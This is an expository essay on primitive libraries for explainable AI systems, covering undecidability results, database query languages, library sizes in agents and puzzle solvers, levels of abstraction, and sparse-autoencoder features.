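*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to show that no method can decide for every AI model whether its outputs will always meet a given standard. The paper proposes starting with a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This resembles a library of primitives. Loops can break such a guarantee. For example, an agent that keeps calling a language model may never finish, even if each call stops after a fixed number of tokens. Limiting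 the number of rounds solves this.

This approach suits properties that carry over from the steps to the whole sequence, such as finishing. Correctness usually doesn't carry over. In the 2021 program for finding the second largest city in France, every primitive worked correctly, but the program returned the second smallest.

A system that is guaranteed to finish can still be hard to check. A 32-bit adder takes 64 input bits, so an exhaustive test has to cover 2<sup>64</sup> combinations, which would take about 585 years at a billion per second. Melo and colleagues accept that checking every input can be intractable even when it is possible in principle.

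In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that even if systems are limited to finite machines that halt, they can only be checked one at a time. No general method can check all finite systems, so a system that rewrites itself may invalidate its own safety certificate. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, which means the system is no longer general. This is a serious problem for general intelligence, but a restaurant assistant doesn't need to be general. DAISY still changes whenever someone teaches it a new program, though, and somebody has to check that program.

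### A language that always finishes

Relational algebra, a database query language that grew out of Edgar Codd's work around 1970, shows what a limited library can and cannot do. Its operations select rows, select columns, join two tables, rename columns, combine the rows of two tables, and subtract one table from another (Schweikardt, Schwentick and Segoufin, *Database theory*, 2011). DAISY's FindAll does much the same as selecting rows. Every query finishes because it applies a fixed number of operations to finite tables.

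No single query in relational algebra can follow chains of every length. Suppose a restaurant's ingredient table shows that the tart contains praline, the praline contains hazelnut paste, and the paste contains hazelnuts. A guest asks whether the tart contains nuts. Looking up the tart gives only "praline". Joining the table with itself gives the hazelnut paste, and a second join gives the hazelnuts. If the chef then puts the tart into a trifle, the same question about the trifle needs a third join.

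Each query can follow connections only up to a fixed distance. In a very long chain of items, each containing the next, two items that are far from each other and from both ends have identical surroundings within that distance. The query therefore can't tell whether the first contains the second or the second contains the first.

Relational algebra can't count arbitrarily many items either, so it can't determine whether the number of dishes is even. But DAISY's restaurant program counts the vegetarian dishes only to check whether there are any, which relational algebra can express.

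Despite these limits, some questions about queries remain undecidable. For example, when a developer simplifies a query, no general method can determine whether the new version will always give the same result as the old one. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which Gumbau Mezquita also uses in his argument about finite systems.

Subtraction causes the difficulty. With only the other five operations, there is a general method for comparing queries, although it can take very long in the worst case. But "Which dishes contain no nuts?" requires subtraction, because the query has to take all the dishes and remove those with nuts. Another option is to keep subtraction and weaken the join. In the *semijoin algebra*, a join can only filter the rows of one table by comparing them with the rows of another, and can't combine rows into longer ones. With this restriction,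 there is again a general method for comparing queries.

*Datalog*, another query language, replaces operations with rules. Two rules are enough for any number of links: a dish contains its listed ingredients, and it contains whatever those ingredients contain. A computer applies the rules until they add nothing new, which must eventually happen because the database is finite. Basic Datalog has no subtraction, but there is still no general method for comparing two queries.

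| Language | Dishes with no nuts on their own ingredient lists | Ingredients at any number of links | Always finishes | General method for comparing queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational algebra without subtraction | no | no | yes | yes |
| Semijoin algebra | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relational algebra | yes | no | yes | no |
| Datalog | no | yes | yes | no |
| Universal language | yes | yes | no | no |

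The number of primitives is a poor guide to these differences. Adding one operation can make a general check impossible, and weakening another can make it possible again.

### When the task grows

Wahde and Virgolin are right that a library need not be universal, as long as developers know what kinds of question the system must answer. A restaurant assistant that only looks up dishes, prices and opening hours can do without recursion. But a slight change to its task, such as checking ingredients for nuts, can make recursion necessary. An assistant with a two-join program would find the nuts in the tart but miss them in the trifle, and could tell a guest with an allergy that the trifle is safe. Its explanation would accurately list the steps it took, but the guest would have to notice that it had stopped one link too early.

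The developer could add a primitive called FindAllIngredients, which follows the links until it finds nothing new. It always finishes, and its explanation is easy to understand: "I checked the ingredients, then their ingredients, and so on to the end." She could instead add general loops, which would also cover many future questions. But if programs can store numbers of any size and do arithmetic with them, loops may make the language universal, and then Rice's theorem applies.

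Database designers have faced this choice for decades. *Computable Queries for Relational Data Bases* (1980) describes extending a limited language with constructs such as iteration or a special operation for following links. SQL, the standard database language, gained a form of recursion in 1999. SQL with recursion and aggregates (operations such as counts and sums) can now express any computation, according to *GQL and SQL/PGQ* (Gheerbrant, Libkin and colleagues, 2025).

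The same thing may be happening with languages for graph databases, which store items and the links between them. Two of these languages, SQL/PGQ and GQL, became international standards in 2023 and 2024. Both make it easy to search for a chain of bank transfers in which each account has a higher balance than the one before. But Gheerbrant and colleagues prove that the patterns at the core of both languages can't express a search for a chain in which each transfer is later than the one before. Customers often want such queries, and several companies have begun to consider extensions.

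Real graph databases have extra features that allow a workaround, which is to find every chain and then remove those with transfers in the wrong order. But the number of chains can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. When Gheerbrant and colleagues tried this on two specialised graph databases, every run timed out once the graph had more than a few dozen accounts.

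## How many primitives have working systems needed?

Systems built for one kind of work have managed with between 15 and 160 primitives. The number depends partly on the tasks and partly on who designed the library and what they counted as a primitive.

### Five libraries and their sizes

DAISY needed 15 primitives for the six types of request in its tests.

*Neuro-symbolic procedural semantics for explainable visual dialogue* (Verheyen, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses 16 primitives to answer series of questions about an image, such as "Are there any triangles?" followed by "How many?" The primitives are based on the functions of CLEVR, a collection of questions about computer-generated images of simple shapes, and extended to handle conversation. One primitive, get-topic, looks up the current topic of conversation so that the system can tell what "its" refers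 to in "What is its colour?"

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes PLVR, a system whose library of 37 primitives comes from records of a language model doing three kinds of tasks: customer service for a shop, troubleshooting for a telephone company, and searching a large registry for the right software tool. The researchers cut the successful training records into 3,141 segments, which a clustering program sorted into 35 groups. A second language model then decided which operations the groups contained and wrote the primitives. They include seven for understanding the user's message and eight for building a tool call.

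The largest of the five libraries is for ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Michael Hodel's language for these puzzles has 160 primitives, such as rotating a grid, recolouring an object or finding the most common colour. According to *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), the language came with 400 programs written by people, one for each training puzzle.

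*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes a newer ARC language with 91 functions. Its designers first wrote two prototypes, one that worked mainly on pixels and whole grids and one that worked on objects, but neither could express enough of the 1,000 training puzzles. They then combined and extended the prototypes in six stages, with help from language models. At each stage they added operations for ideas that occurred in at least three puzzles, and merged recurring patterns into shared functions.

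| Library | Domain | Primitives | Tasks | Did the set have to grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAISY | information for drivers and tourists | 15 | 6 types of request | not after the first three |
| Visual dialogue system | questions about simple images | 16 | 2 collections of dialogues | yes, beyond CLEVR's functions |
| PLVR | customer service and tool use | 37 | 3 kinds of task | 22 primitives serve only one kind |
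| Hodel's language | ARC puzzles | 160 | 400 puzzles | released with a program for each puzzle |
| Newer ARC language | ARC puzzles | 91 | based on 1,000 puzzles | yes, in six stages |

The two ARC languages show how much the number of primitives depends on the designers. The newer one has little more than half as many, although its designers worked from more than twice as many puzzles. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Hodel's language has a working program for each of its 400 puzzles, while the newer language's three-puzzle rule excludes operations that only one or two puzzles need.

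### The logarithmic conjecture

Wahde and Virgolin expect the number of primitives to stay small because each one is so general. They think that after the first few tasks, the number will rise "logarithmically or even slower" with the number of tasks. Their evidence is that they defined all 15 of DAISY's primitives for the first three of its six training examples and needed no new ones for the other three.

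Under logarithmic growth, a library for *T* tasks needs *a* + *b* log<sub>2</sub> *T* primitives, where *a* and *b* are constants, so each doubling of the tasks adds the same number, *b*. One alternative is square-root growth, *c*√*T*, under which a hundred times the tasks need ten times the primitives. Suppose that a library starts with 15 primitives for six tasks, and that logarithmic growth adds three per doubling:

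| Tasks | Logarithmic growth | Square-root growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | 18 | 21 |
| 600 | 35 | 150 |
| 60,000 | 55 | 1,500 |

A developer could learn 55 primitives, but probably not 1,500. But at twelve tasks the two curves are only three primitives apart, so an experiment with six examples can't distinguish them well.

DAISY's examples are also very similar. In each one, the agent finds an item in a small database and reports something about it. An agent that can already do this for three types of item should not need new operations for a fourth. Teaching DAISY to split a bill or change a booking would have been a harder test.

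PLVR covers more varied work, and its library looks less favourable to the conjecture. Fifteen of its 37 primitives serve more than one of the three kinds of task. The other 22 serve only one kind each, or about seven per kind. If every further kind also needed about seven primitives of its own, the library would grow linearly, reaching about 88 primitives for ten kinds. Growth might well be slower, because some of the 22 could prove useful for other kinds, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* does not claim that its primitives transfer to other domains.

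How plausible the conjecture is therefore depends on what counts as a "task". A system may need hardly any new primitives to help a thousand more customers with faulty phones, but it would probably need more than that to take on a thousand new lines of work.

### Libraries that agents build for themselves

Agents that write their own tools provide much longer growth curves. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with no tools. When it gets a question that its tools can't handle, a language model writes a new tool in Python. After each batch of questions, the system merges tools that do similar jobs.

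Li and colleagues gave the agent the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects, and it ended up with 97 tools. Growth in the number of tools slowed, then picked up between about questions 2,000 and 2,400, when the questions moved from mostly mathematics to social sciences and other fields. The agent then worked through four more benchmarks, adding 23 tools for the first (long web searches), eight for the second (finance) and none for the last two.

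The number of tools levelled off while the subject stayed the same and rose when it changed, which fits the pattern in PLVR's library. The early tools also mattered most. Li and colleagues froze the library at several points and tested each version on 200 questions. Accuracy rose sharply between the versions frozen 10% and 40% of the way through, and only slightly after that.

The curve still doesn't show which formula is right. Li and colleagues measure convergence by dividing the number of tools created by the number of times the agent has used a tool. This ratio approaches zero if the library stops growing, but also if the library grows with the square root of the number of uses. For example, a library might have 100 tools after 10,000 uses and 1,000 after a million. The ratio would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 even though the library had become ten times larger.

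The language model that runs the agent also affects the count. Starting from nothing on the web-search benchmark, the agent created 75 tools with GPT-5 and 47 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper gives 34 in one table and 16 in another.

In *Memento-Skills* (2026), a different agent went from five skills to 235 after training on 788 questions from the same exam, Humanity's Last Exam. That is more than twice as many as the Yunjue Agent's 97 tools, from less than a third of the questions. The same agent had only 41 skills after training on 100 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. It therefore had nearly six times as many skills after training on nearly eight times as many questions. If skills grew with the square root of the number of questions, it would have had less than three times as many. But the exam questions covered eight academic fields,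 so the agent had more to learn from each hundred.

Stronger models often keep smaller libraries. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 166 office tasks, such as updating accounts and checking documents for fraud. The tasks were grouped into 20 families of eight or nine that follow the same workflow. After each task, the model could add, rewrite or delete skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 created about one skill per family, and its completion rate rose from 63% without skills to 71% with them. Qwen-Coder-Next created more than five per family and gained nothing. But a small library did not always help. GPT-5.3 Codex also created about one skill per family, and its completion rate fell from 52% to 46%.

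Similarly, *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly compact library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o collected more skills and used them less. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Zhao and colleagues emptied the library after each family, so their results show that one skill can cover a workflow, but not whether twenty workflows need twenty skills.

Deleting skills helps too. An unrelated paper, also titled *SkillFlow* (2026), describes a system that created about 63 skills during training and repeatedly removed those that contributed too little. It ended with about 11, which covered seven task categories.

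### Large libraries that nobody uses

A library can also grow without becoming more useful. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems designed to build reusable tools for mathematics. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones), but in the published records of its successful proofs, only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE, which writes Python functions, finished with 15, the same number of parts as DAISY. Across 3,201 test questions, it reused them in only three correct solutions.

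Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then stopped TroVE from reusing its library but let it make the same number of attempts at each question. Accuracy improved in three of the four subjects they tested. They suspect the questions had too little in common beyond operations that Python's standard libraries already provide. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up with newer models, found no LEGO-Prover lemma that appeared word for word in more than one successful proof.

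| System | What it worked on | Size of its library |
|---|---|---|
| Yunjue Agent | 2,500 exam questions | 97 tools |
| Yunjue Agent | the same, then four more benchmarks | 128 tools |
| Memento-Skills agent | 100 assistant questions | 41 skills |
| Memento-Skills agent | 788 exam questions | 235 skills |
| SkillFlow system with deletion | 7 categories of task | about 11 skills, out of 63 created |
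| TroVE | 3,201 mathematics questions | 15 functions |
| LEGO-Prover | theorems from mathematics competitions | over 20,000 lemmas |

To learn how many primitives a task needs, developers should therefore count the programs that use each one. FindAll appears in DAISY's programs for both cities and vegetarian dishes, which is better evidence of its value than its inclusion in a library of 15 primitives.

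### How counts mislead

One reason to distrust these figures is that a single primitive can do many different things, depending on its arguments. The visual dialogue system's filter primitive takes a category such as "green", "cube" or "large", and picks out the objects in it. On images, it relies on neural networks trained to recognise particular categories. To make the system recognise pyramids, the developers would have to train another network, but the library would still have 16 primitives. Similarly, one of the Yunjue Agent's most popular tools evaluates mathematical expressions, so it covers a huge range of formulas.

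Zhao and colleagues go further, labeling each step in their descriptions of office work with a single general word, such as "read", "retrieve", "compute" or "output". "Compute" can mean working out a company's rolling balances in one workflow and the correlation between two industries in another. A short list of such words can describe almost any office task, but "I computed the result" would explain very little.

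Designers also draw the line between primitives and programs in different places. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) describes a system for CLEVR-style images that starts with much simpler operations than CLEVR's own functions, including "if" and "cons", which adds an item to the front of a list. The researchers chose such simple operations because they wanted the system to learn the higher-level ones itself. CLEVR's primitives are therefore programs in this system.

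What counts as a primitive can be unclear even within one library. In Verheyen and colleagues' system, the primitive exist-or-count just calls one of two others, exist or count, depending on the type of the previous question. Hodel's 160 primitives include 21 that take other functions as arguments, such as "compose", which joins two functions into one. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) leaves out these 21, along with 20 others that could cause errors or did no meaningful work, and uses the remaining 119. PLVR's count of 37 primitives, by contrast, leaves out 125 rules that its programs also use.

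Primitives can also grow while their number stays the same. *SkillZip* (2026) reports that agents' skills became about five times as long, on average, after five rounds of revision. Each revision added rules and exceptions, many of them repetitive. Similarly, if DAISY's developers kept adding options to FindAll, it could do more and more while the library stayed at 15 primitives.

The number of primitives a system needs also depends on the benchmark. CLEVR's creators generated its questions automatically from a fixed list of functions, so a library that contains those functions can express every question in the collection. We can't infer from this how many primitives people's own questions would need. Verheyen and colleagues introduce their method with the question "Are there more squares than circles?", which they answer with a primitive called greater-than. The finished system would need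 a seventeenth primitive to answer that question, because greater-than is not among its 16, yet it scored over 99% on both of its collections of dialogues.

### A list of primitives for every meaning

Linguists have been looking for a complete set of primitives for much longer. In the early 1970s, Anna Wierzbicka developed Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a theory that every language shares a core of simple meanings, called semantic primes. No prime can be defined in simpler words, but together they should be enough to define every other word. For example, to explain that someone broke something, a linguist writes that the person did something to it, that because of this something happened to it at that moment, and that afterwards it was no longer one thing.

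Wierzbicka proposed 14 primes in 1972. The list grew to 60 by 2002 as she and other linguists, notably Cliff Goddard, analysed more vocabulary in more languages. It now has 65, including "I", "good", "because", "before" and "touch". The original list was therefore far too short, but growth has slowed sharply, as Wahde and Virgolin would hope.

The slowdown is less reassuring than it looks, because the linguists also use *semantic molecules*. These are words such as "hands", "mother" and "round", which can be defined with primes but are used whole in the definitions of other words. Some may exist in every language, while others are specific to particular cultures. They serve the same purpose as GetLargest, the two-step primitive that made a library of 15 more economical. The count of 65 excludes them, just as PLVR's count of 37 excludes its rules.

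Critics dispute both the list and the definitions. The linguist Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no words for "one", "two" or "all", three of the primitives on the list. Wierzbicka rejected his analysis. The definitions can also be too loose. The definition of "break" seems to fit snipping a thread with scissors, which nobody would call breaking it.

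Even supporters of the theory use more than the 65 primes when they write for the public. They developed Minimal English, a reduced form of English for non-specialists who need to write clearly or produce text that is easy to translate. Its vocabulary includes the primes, the molecules thought to be universal, and other useful words that aren't universal.

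## How high-level must a primitive be?

A library can have a sensible number of primitives that are at the wrong level. A system could answer "Which is the largest city in France?" from the six-item database above in at least three ways.

At the lowest level, the program's only primitive compares two bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that a computer uses to store text and larger numbers. To check whether a city belongs to France, the program compares the name of its country with "France" letter by letter. To compare two populations, it starts with the most significant byte of each. Paris's population of 2,100,000 is stored in four bytes as 0, 32, 11, 32, and Marseille's 880,000 as 0, 13, 109, 128. The first bytes are equal, and the second show that Paris is larger. Not counting the checks for where words end, the program answers the question in 44 comparisons: 19 to find the cities, 19 to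 find the French ones and 6 to sort them.

DAISY's operations for finding, sorting and selecting are at the middle level. At the highest level, a single primitive called AnswerGeographyQuestion takes the question and returns "Paris".

| Primitives | Steps | A line from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Byte comparison | 44 | I compared 32 with 13, and 32 was larger |
| Find, sort and select | 5 | I sorted them by population, largest first |
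| AnswerGeographyQuestion | 1 | I answered the geography question |

Two tests help to judge these levels. A step passes the first, the *prediction test*, if a reader can predict its output from its name and arguments, given the data it works on. Anyone can predict the result of comparing 32 with 13, and anyone with a list of cities can predict what SortDescending will do to it. But a reader can predict the output of AnswerGeographyQuestion only if she already knows the answer.

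A step passes the *exposure test* if it shows the decision that the reader wants to question. Suppose a user thinks the largest city is the one with the greatest area. The five-step explanation contains the word "population", so he can see where the system's definition differs from his. The byte comparisons depend on the same decision, but he would have to work out that some of the numbers in those 44 lines are populations. AnswerGeographyQuestion doesn't show the decision at all.

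A primitive can pass one test and fail the other. Most people could predict the output of FindLargestCity because they would take "largest" to mean population, but the step doesn't show that it compares cities by population. A step called Process, with the arguments "cities" and "population", shows that population matters but not what happens to the cities.

The result of the exposure test also depends on who is asking. A developer who wants to know what happens to a city with no recorded population has to look inside SortDescending, so the middle level is too high for her.

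### Eleven acts for every event

In 1969 Roger Schank introduced Conceptual Dependency, a theory that reduces ordinary verbs to a few primitive acts. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* lists eleven. ATRANS transfers possession, PTRANS moves something to another place, MTRANS passes on information, MBUILD forms a new thought, and INGEST takes something into the body. The other six are mostly simple physical acts, such as grasping an object or moving a body part.

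Schank wanted sentences with the same meaning to have the same representation, whatever words they used. "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary received a book from John" both become an ATRANS of the book from John to Mary. This greatly reduces the number of inference rules a programmer has to write. One rule, that after an ATRANS the new owner has the object and the old owner doesn't, covers giving, selling, donating and stealing.

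Merging the acts further would have produced false inferences. After an MTRANS, the person who passed on the information still has it. If a single primitive covered both kinds of transfer, the system would conclude that a teacher forgets what she teaches.

Even with eleven acts, the theory loses distinctions that matter. If "give" and "steal" are both ATRANS, the act alone doesn't show whether the owner consented. Adding details can restore the difference, but it makes the representation longer. For example, "Mary ate soup with a spoon" becomes an INGEST of the soup, which requires a PTRANS of the spoon to her mouth, which in turn requires her to GRASP the spoon and MOVE her hand. A reader who only wants to know whether Mary has had lunch needs just the INGEST.

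Social verbs expand even more. Suppose Anna bets Tom ten euros that it will rain. Anna has to MTRANS to Tom that he will ATRANS ten euros to her if it rains, and that she will ATRANS ten euros to him if it doesn't. Tom has to MTRANS the same terms back. The verb "bet" becomes six acts, which a reader has to recombine to recognise the bet.

Critics called Schank's acts arbitrary and incomplete, and the approach fell out of favour as statistical methods took over. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* tests whether the acts reflect something real by trying to rediscover them through compression. Its system starts with four generic operations: add a fact, remove a fact, change a value, and move a value from one owner to another. It derives counterparts of ATRANS, PTRANS and MTRANS from 500 artificial events.

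It also adds a higher-level operation for "mail", which combines a change of owner with a change of place. In the paper's simplified count, describing "John mailed Mary the book" takes 10 bits with the generic operations and 6 with the new one. Once the system has the specialised operations, it stops using the four generic ones.

This is weak evidence that Schank found the natural units of events, because the templates for the artificial events followed his categories. A library with six of his acts and a variant of PTRANS covered only about 10% of 2,000 everyday events described by crowdworkers. On these events, the system most often used operations that change what people want, how they feel and what they are like. But the dataset's labels include wants, reactions and attributes, so these operations may reflect the choices of the people who designed the labels. The comparison also leaves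 out that Schank treated feelings as states rather than acts.

### How a library finds its own level

DreamCoder, the system that builds its library by minimising description length, works in a cycle of three phases:

1. *Wake.* The system receives tasks defined by examples, such as turning 1, 2, 3 into 2, 4, 6. It searches for programs that solve them, trying the most probable ones first.
2. *Abstraction.* It rewrites the successful programs in equivalent forms, looks for pieces that they share, and adds those that save bits overall to the library.
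3. *Dreaming.* It trains a neural network to predict which primitives a task will need. The training data are tasks it has solved and random programs that it makes up from the library.

The rewriting matters because two programs can share an idea without sharing any obvious code. In one *DreamCoder* example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. The system's limits allow about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite them. Some reveal a common piece called "map", which applies any operation to each item of a list.

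New primitives can then serve as parts of later ones. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find its maximum, then to find its *n*th largest number, and finally to sort it. The finished sorting program has five function calls. The same program written with only the starting primitives has 32, and finding it by brute force would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

The difficulty of the search is roughly *b*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the length of the program and *b* is the number of plausible functions at each point. A new primitive increases *b* slightly but can reduce *d* greatly. Across the tested domains, systems with more layers in their libraries also tended to solve more tasks. So high-level primitives help a machine that only has to find programs, just as they help a reader.

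A primitive that helps the machine may not help the reader. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and had to solve 20 introductory programming tasks. It learned "fold", which combines the items of a list into a result one by one, and its counterpart "unfold", then defined its other list operations with them. Fold is very useful for compressing programs because counting, adding up and filtering can all be written as folds. Functional programmers can easily predict what fold does, but a restaurant guest can't tell what a system did from the explanation "I folded the menu".

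*DreamCoder* describes its learned libraries as interpretable, and notes that the sorting program reads naturally as "get the *n*th largest number, for *n* = 1, 2, 3" and so on. But this is the developers' own reading of their system. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamCoder's libraries as "not necessarily interpretable", because readers need to know both the domain and lambda calculus, a notation that builds programs from functions without names.

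### What a name adds

Grand and colleagues' LILO system adds language models to DreamCoder's cycle. One model writes candidate programs. A faster compression program called Stitch then finds the pieces they share, and a second language model gives each piece a name and a short description.

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) introduced Stitch, which builds abstractions from the top down, leaving the details open at first, and uses existing programs to decide which unfinished candidates to pursue. According to Grand and colleagues, it is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step. This speed lets LILO rebuild its whole library in every cycle and drop primitives that no longer help.

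Stitch labels its abstractions only with numbers. In a set of text-editing tasks, for instance, it found the pattern "a or e or i or o or u" in many programs and called it fn_42. The language model renamed it "vowel_regex" based on how the programs used it (a regex is a pattern for matching text). The model could then use that name to interpret other abstractions, such as one that replaces consonants.

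Grand and colleagues measured how much the names helped the language model that writes the programs. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks it solved over three runs, without the systematic search that the full system also uses:

| Tasks | No library | Library without names | Library with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 76.1 | 53.2 | 62.9 |
| Questions about images | 88.7 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
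| Drawing | 32.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Unnamed abstractions made the model worse on all three sets of tasks, though the results varied a lot between runs. A program made of fn_42 and fn_43 is shorter than the original, but the model could no longer interpret it. Giving the abstractions descriptive names recovered less than half of the lost performance in text editing, most of it in questions about images, and none of it in drawing. The library of abstractions was more useful when combined with systematic search. The full system solved 49% of the drawing tasks, while the language model and search solved 38% without a library.

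The reader in this experiment was Codex, an early language model, so the figures are only indirect evidence about people. Other researchers have tested people by timing how long they take to follow explanations with newly defined terms. Still, the Codex experiment separates two things that description length combines: where to draw a primitive's boundary, which compression determines, and whether a reader can use the primitive without reading its definition, which the name determines.

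Some of the names were poor. The model named two polygon-drawing functions after their loops of moving and turning rather than the shapes they draw. It also wrote that one of them doubles the length of the sides, when the length stays the same. A wrong description is worse than a name like "fn_34", because a reader who trusts it will predict the wrong drawing instead of looking up the function.

A primitive's name can also be accurate only for certain data. LILO defines a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel, which works if the text contains only letters. In "Room 7", the primitive would also match the space and the 7.

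### Finer parts and more wiring

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a general way to compare explanations at different levels. It describes a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. Each box is a component that computes something, and the wires show which results it receives. An explanation of the model combines the explanations of each box according to the diagram, and it has to agree with what the model does.

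They call an explanation *compositionally faithful* if someone could use it to reconstruct the function of every component it explains, to within a chosen tolerance. For each component *f*, the condition is

*d*(*f*, *f*\*) ≤ ε

where *f*\* is the reconstruction, *d* measures how far it differs from the original, and ε is the tolerance. The condition rules out empty explanations. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is true, but nobody could rebuild the component from it. AnswerGeographyQuestion fails for the same reason. The condition is therefore a stricter relative of the prediction test, since the reader has to be able to work out the step's whole function instead of one output.

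Among faithful explanations, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the lowest *compositional description length*:

total = bits for the wiring + bits for the components + bits for interpreting the components

Splitting a component into smaller ones usually makes each part simpler, but it adds boxes and wires to the diagram. In one worked example, a model takes 64 input numbers and produces scores for two animals and two colours. Each parameter takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

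| Version | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour, with a shared part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, but colour no longer uses the shared part | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last version is the shortest. It is also the easiest to explain, because a reader can study the colour path without the animal path. But splitting doesn't always help. If each of the 200 parameters had its own box, the boxes alone would take 3,200 bits, not counting the wires. Anyone could follow the one multiplication in each box, but the explanation would have the same problem as a circuit of NAND gates.

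The table leaves out the third term, the bits needed to interpret the components, because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues state that a finer version improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in the wiring and components as it adds in interpretation. A statistician needs fewer bits than a diner to interpret a median, so the best level can differ for two people looking at the same model.

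Nobody can yet measure this term well. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves an explanation if the code ranks models in the same order as people would rank them for ease of interpretation. Researchers would need to know that order to choose the code. The paper offers the conjecture that people can understand most of a capable model's important behaviour as a reason to expect that compression often helps anyway, but it doesn't assume the conjecture is true.

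### Features that keep splitting

If neural networks had a natural set of basic parts, designers could use those parts to decide how high-level the primitives should be. Researchers can look for such parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a large dictionary of features and represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few of them. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, then look at the inputs that activate each feature to work out what it means.

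*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that the features a sparse autoencoder finds change with the size of its dictionary. In an example from earlier work, a small dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, that feature splits into three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

To test whether larger dictionaries only split old features, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the network's activity, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information that the smaller dictionary already captured more coarsely.

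The features in the large dictionaries weren't basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, and it rebuilt each one from about four of 2,304 simpler features. It rebuilt the feature for Albert Einstein, for example, from features for science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The rebuilt versions were approximate, capturing about 55% of the variation in the originals.

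Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why large dictionaries contain features that combine ideas. With three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, but each object needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, each object needs only one. Because training rewards descriptions with few active features, a large dictionary tends to learn "blue square". Similarly, a developer who adds GetLargest to a library makes the library larger to save a step.

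Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of basic units, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. They tested only two small language models and leave open whether basic units exist.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what the splitting means. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) argues that it comes from the method. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" feature would be active only when a "dog" feature is. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain such a pair. It has to divide "dog" into separate breeds, or stop "dog" from responding to labradors. As the dictionary grows, the splitting continues, and in the extreme case every piece of data can have its own feature. This would happen even if the network had a good concept of a dog, so the splitting reveals little about the network.

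Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend natural units. They assume that a network builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, with only a few active at a time. If these features occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. For example, such a dictionary might have one feature for "tree beside a sidewalk". Describing a tree on its own would then take a second feature to remove the sidewalk, so separate features for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better.

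The theory predicts that common features survive as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and came back at larger ones. In the example they examined, the feature didn't disappear if the smaller dictionaries could use more features per input, which suggests that too strict a limit on features per input causes much of the splitting.

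Both papers may be right, because they study different conditions. Dorrell's proofs concern a method that penalises the total activity of the features, while Peng and colleagues fix how many features can be active at once. Their guarantee also applies only to dictionaries smaller than the supposed set of basic features. And the 70% figure includes approximate matches, yet still leaves almost a third of the features without a stable match.

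### Natural units don't settle the level

Peng and colleagues also note that nearly all human languages have words for ideas such as "river", "five" and "drink". This makes it plausible that some units are better than others for almost everyone. "Sidewalktree" would be a bad word in any language, and a primitive that sorts a list and then returns the name of its third item would be a bad primitive for most systems.

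But even if natural units exist, they exist at several levels. In the largest dictionary, Peng and colleagues found a feature for food, a narrower one for potatoes and an even narrower one for hash browns. All three may be natural, but a doctor asking about a patient's diet might need the food feature, while a cook might need the one for hash browns. A designer can use a theory of natural units to decide which primitives to consider, but not which to use in a particular explanation.

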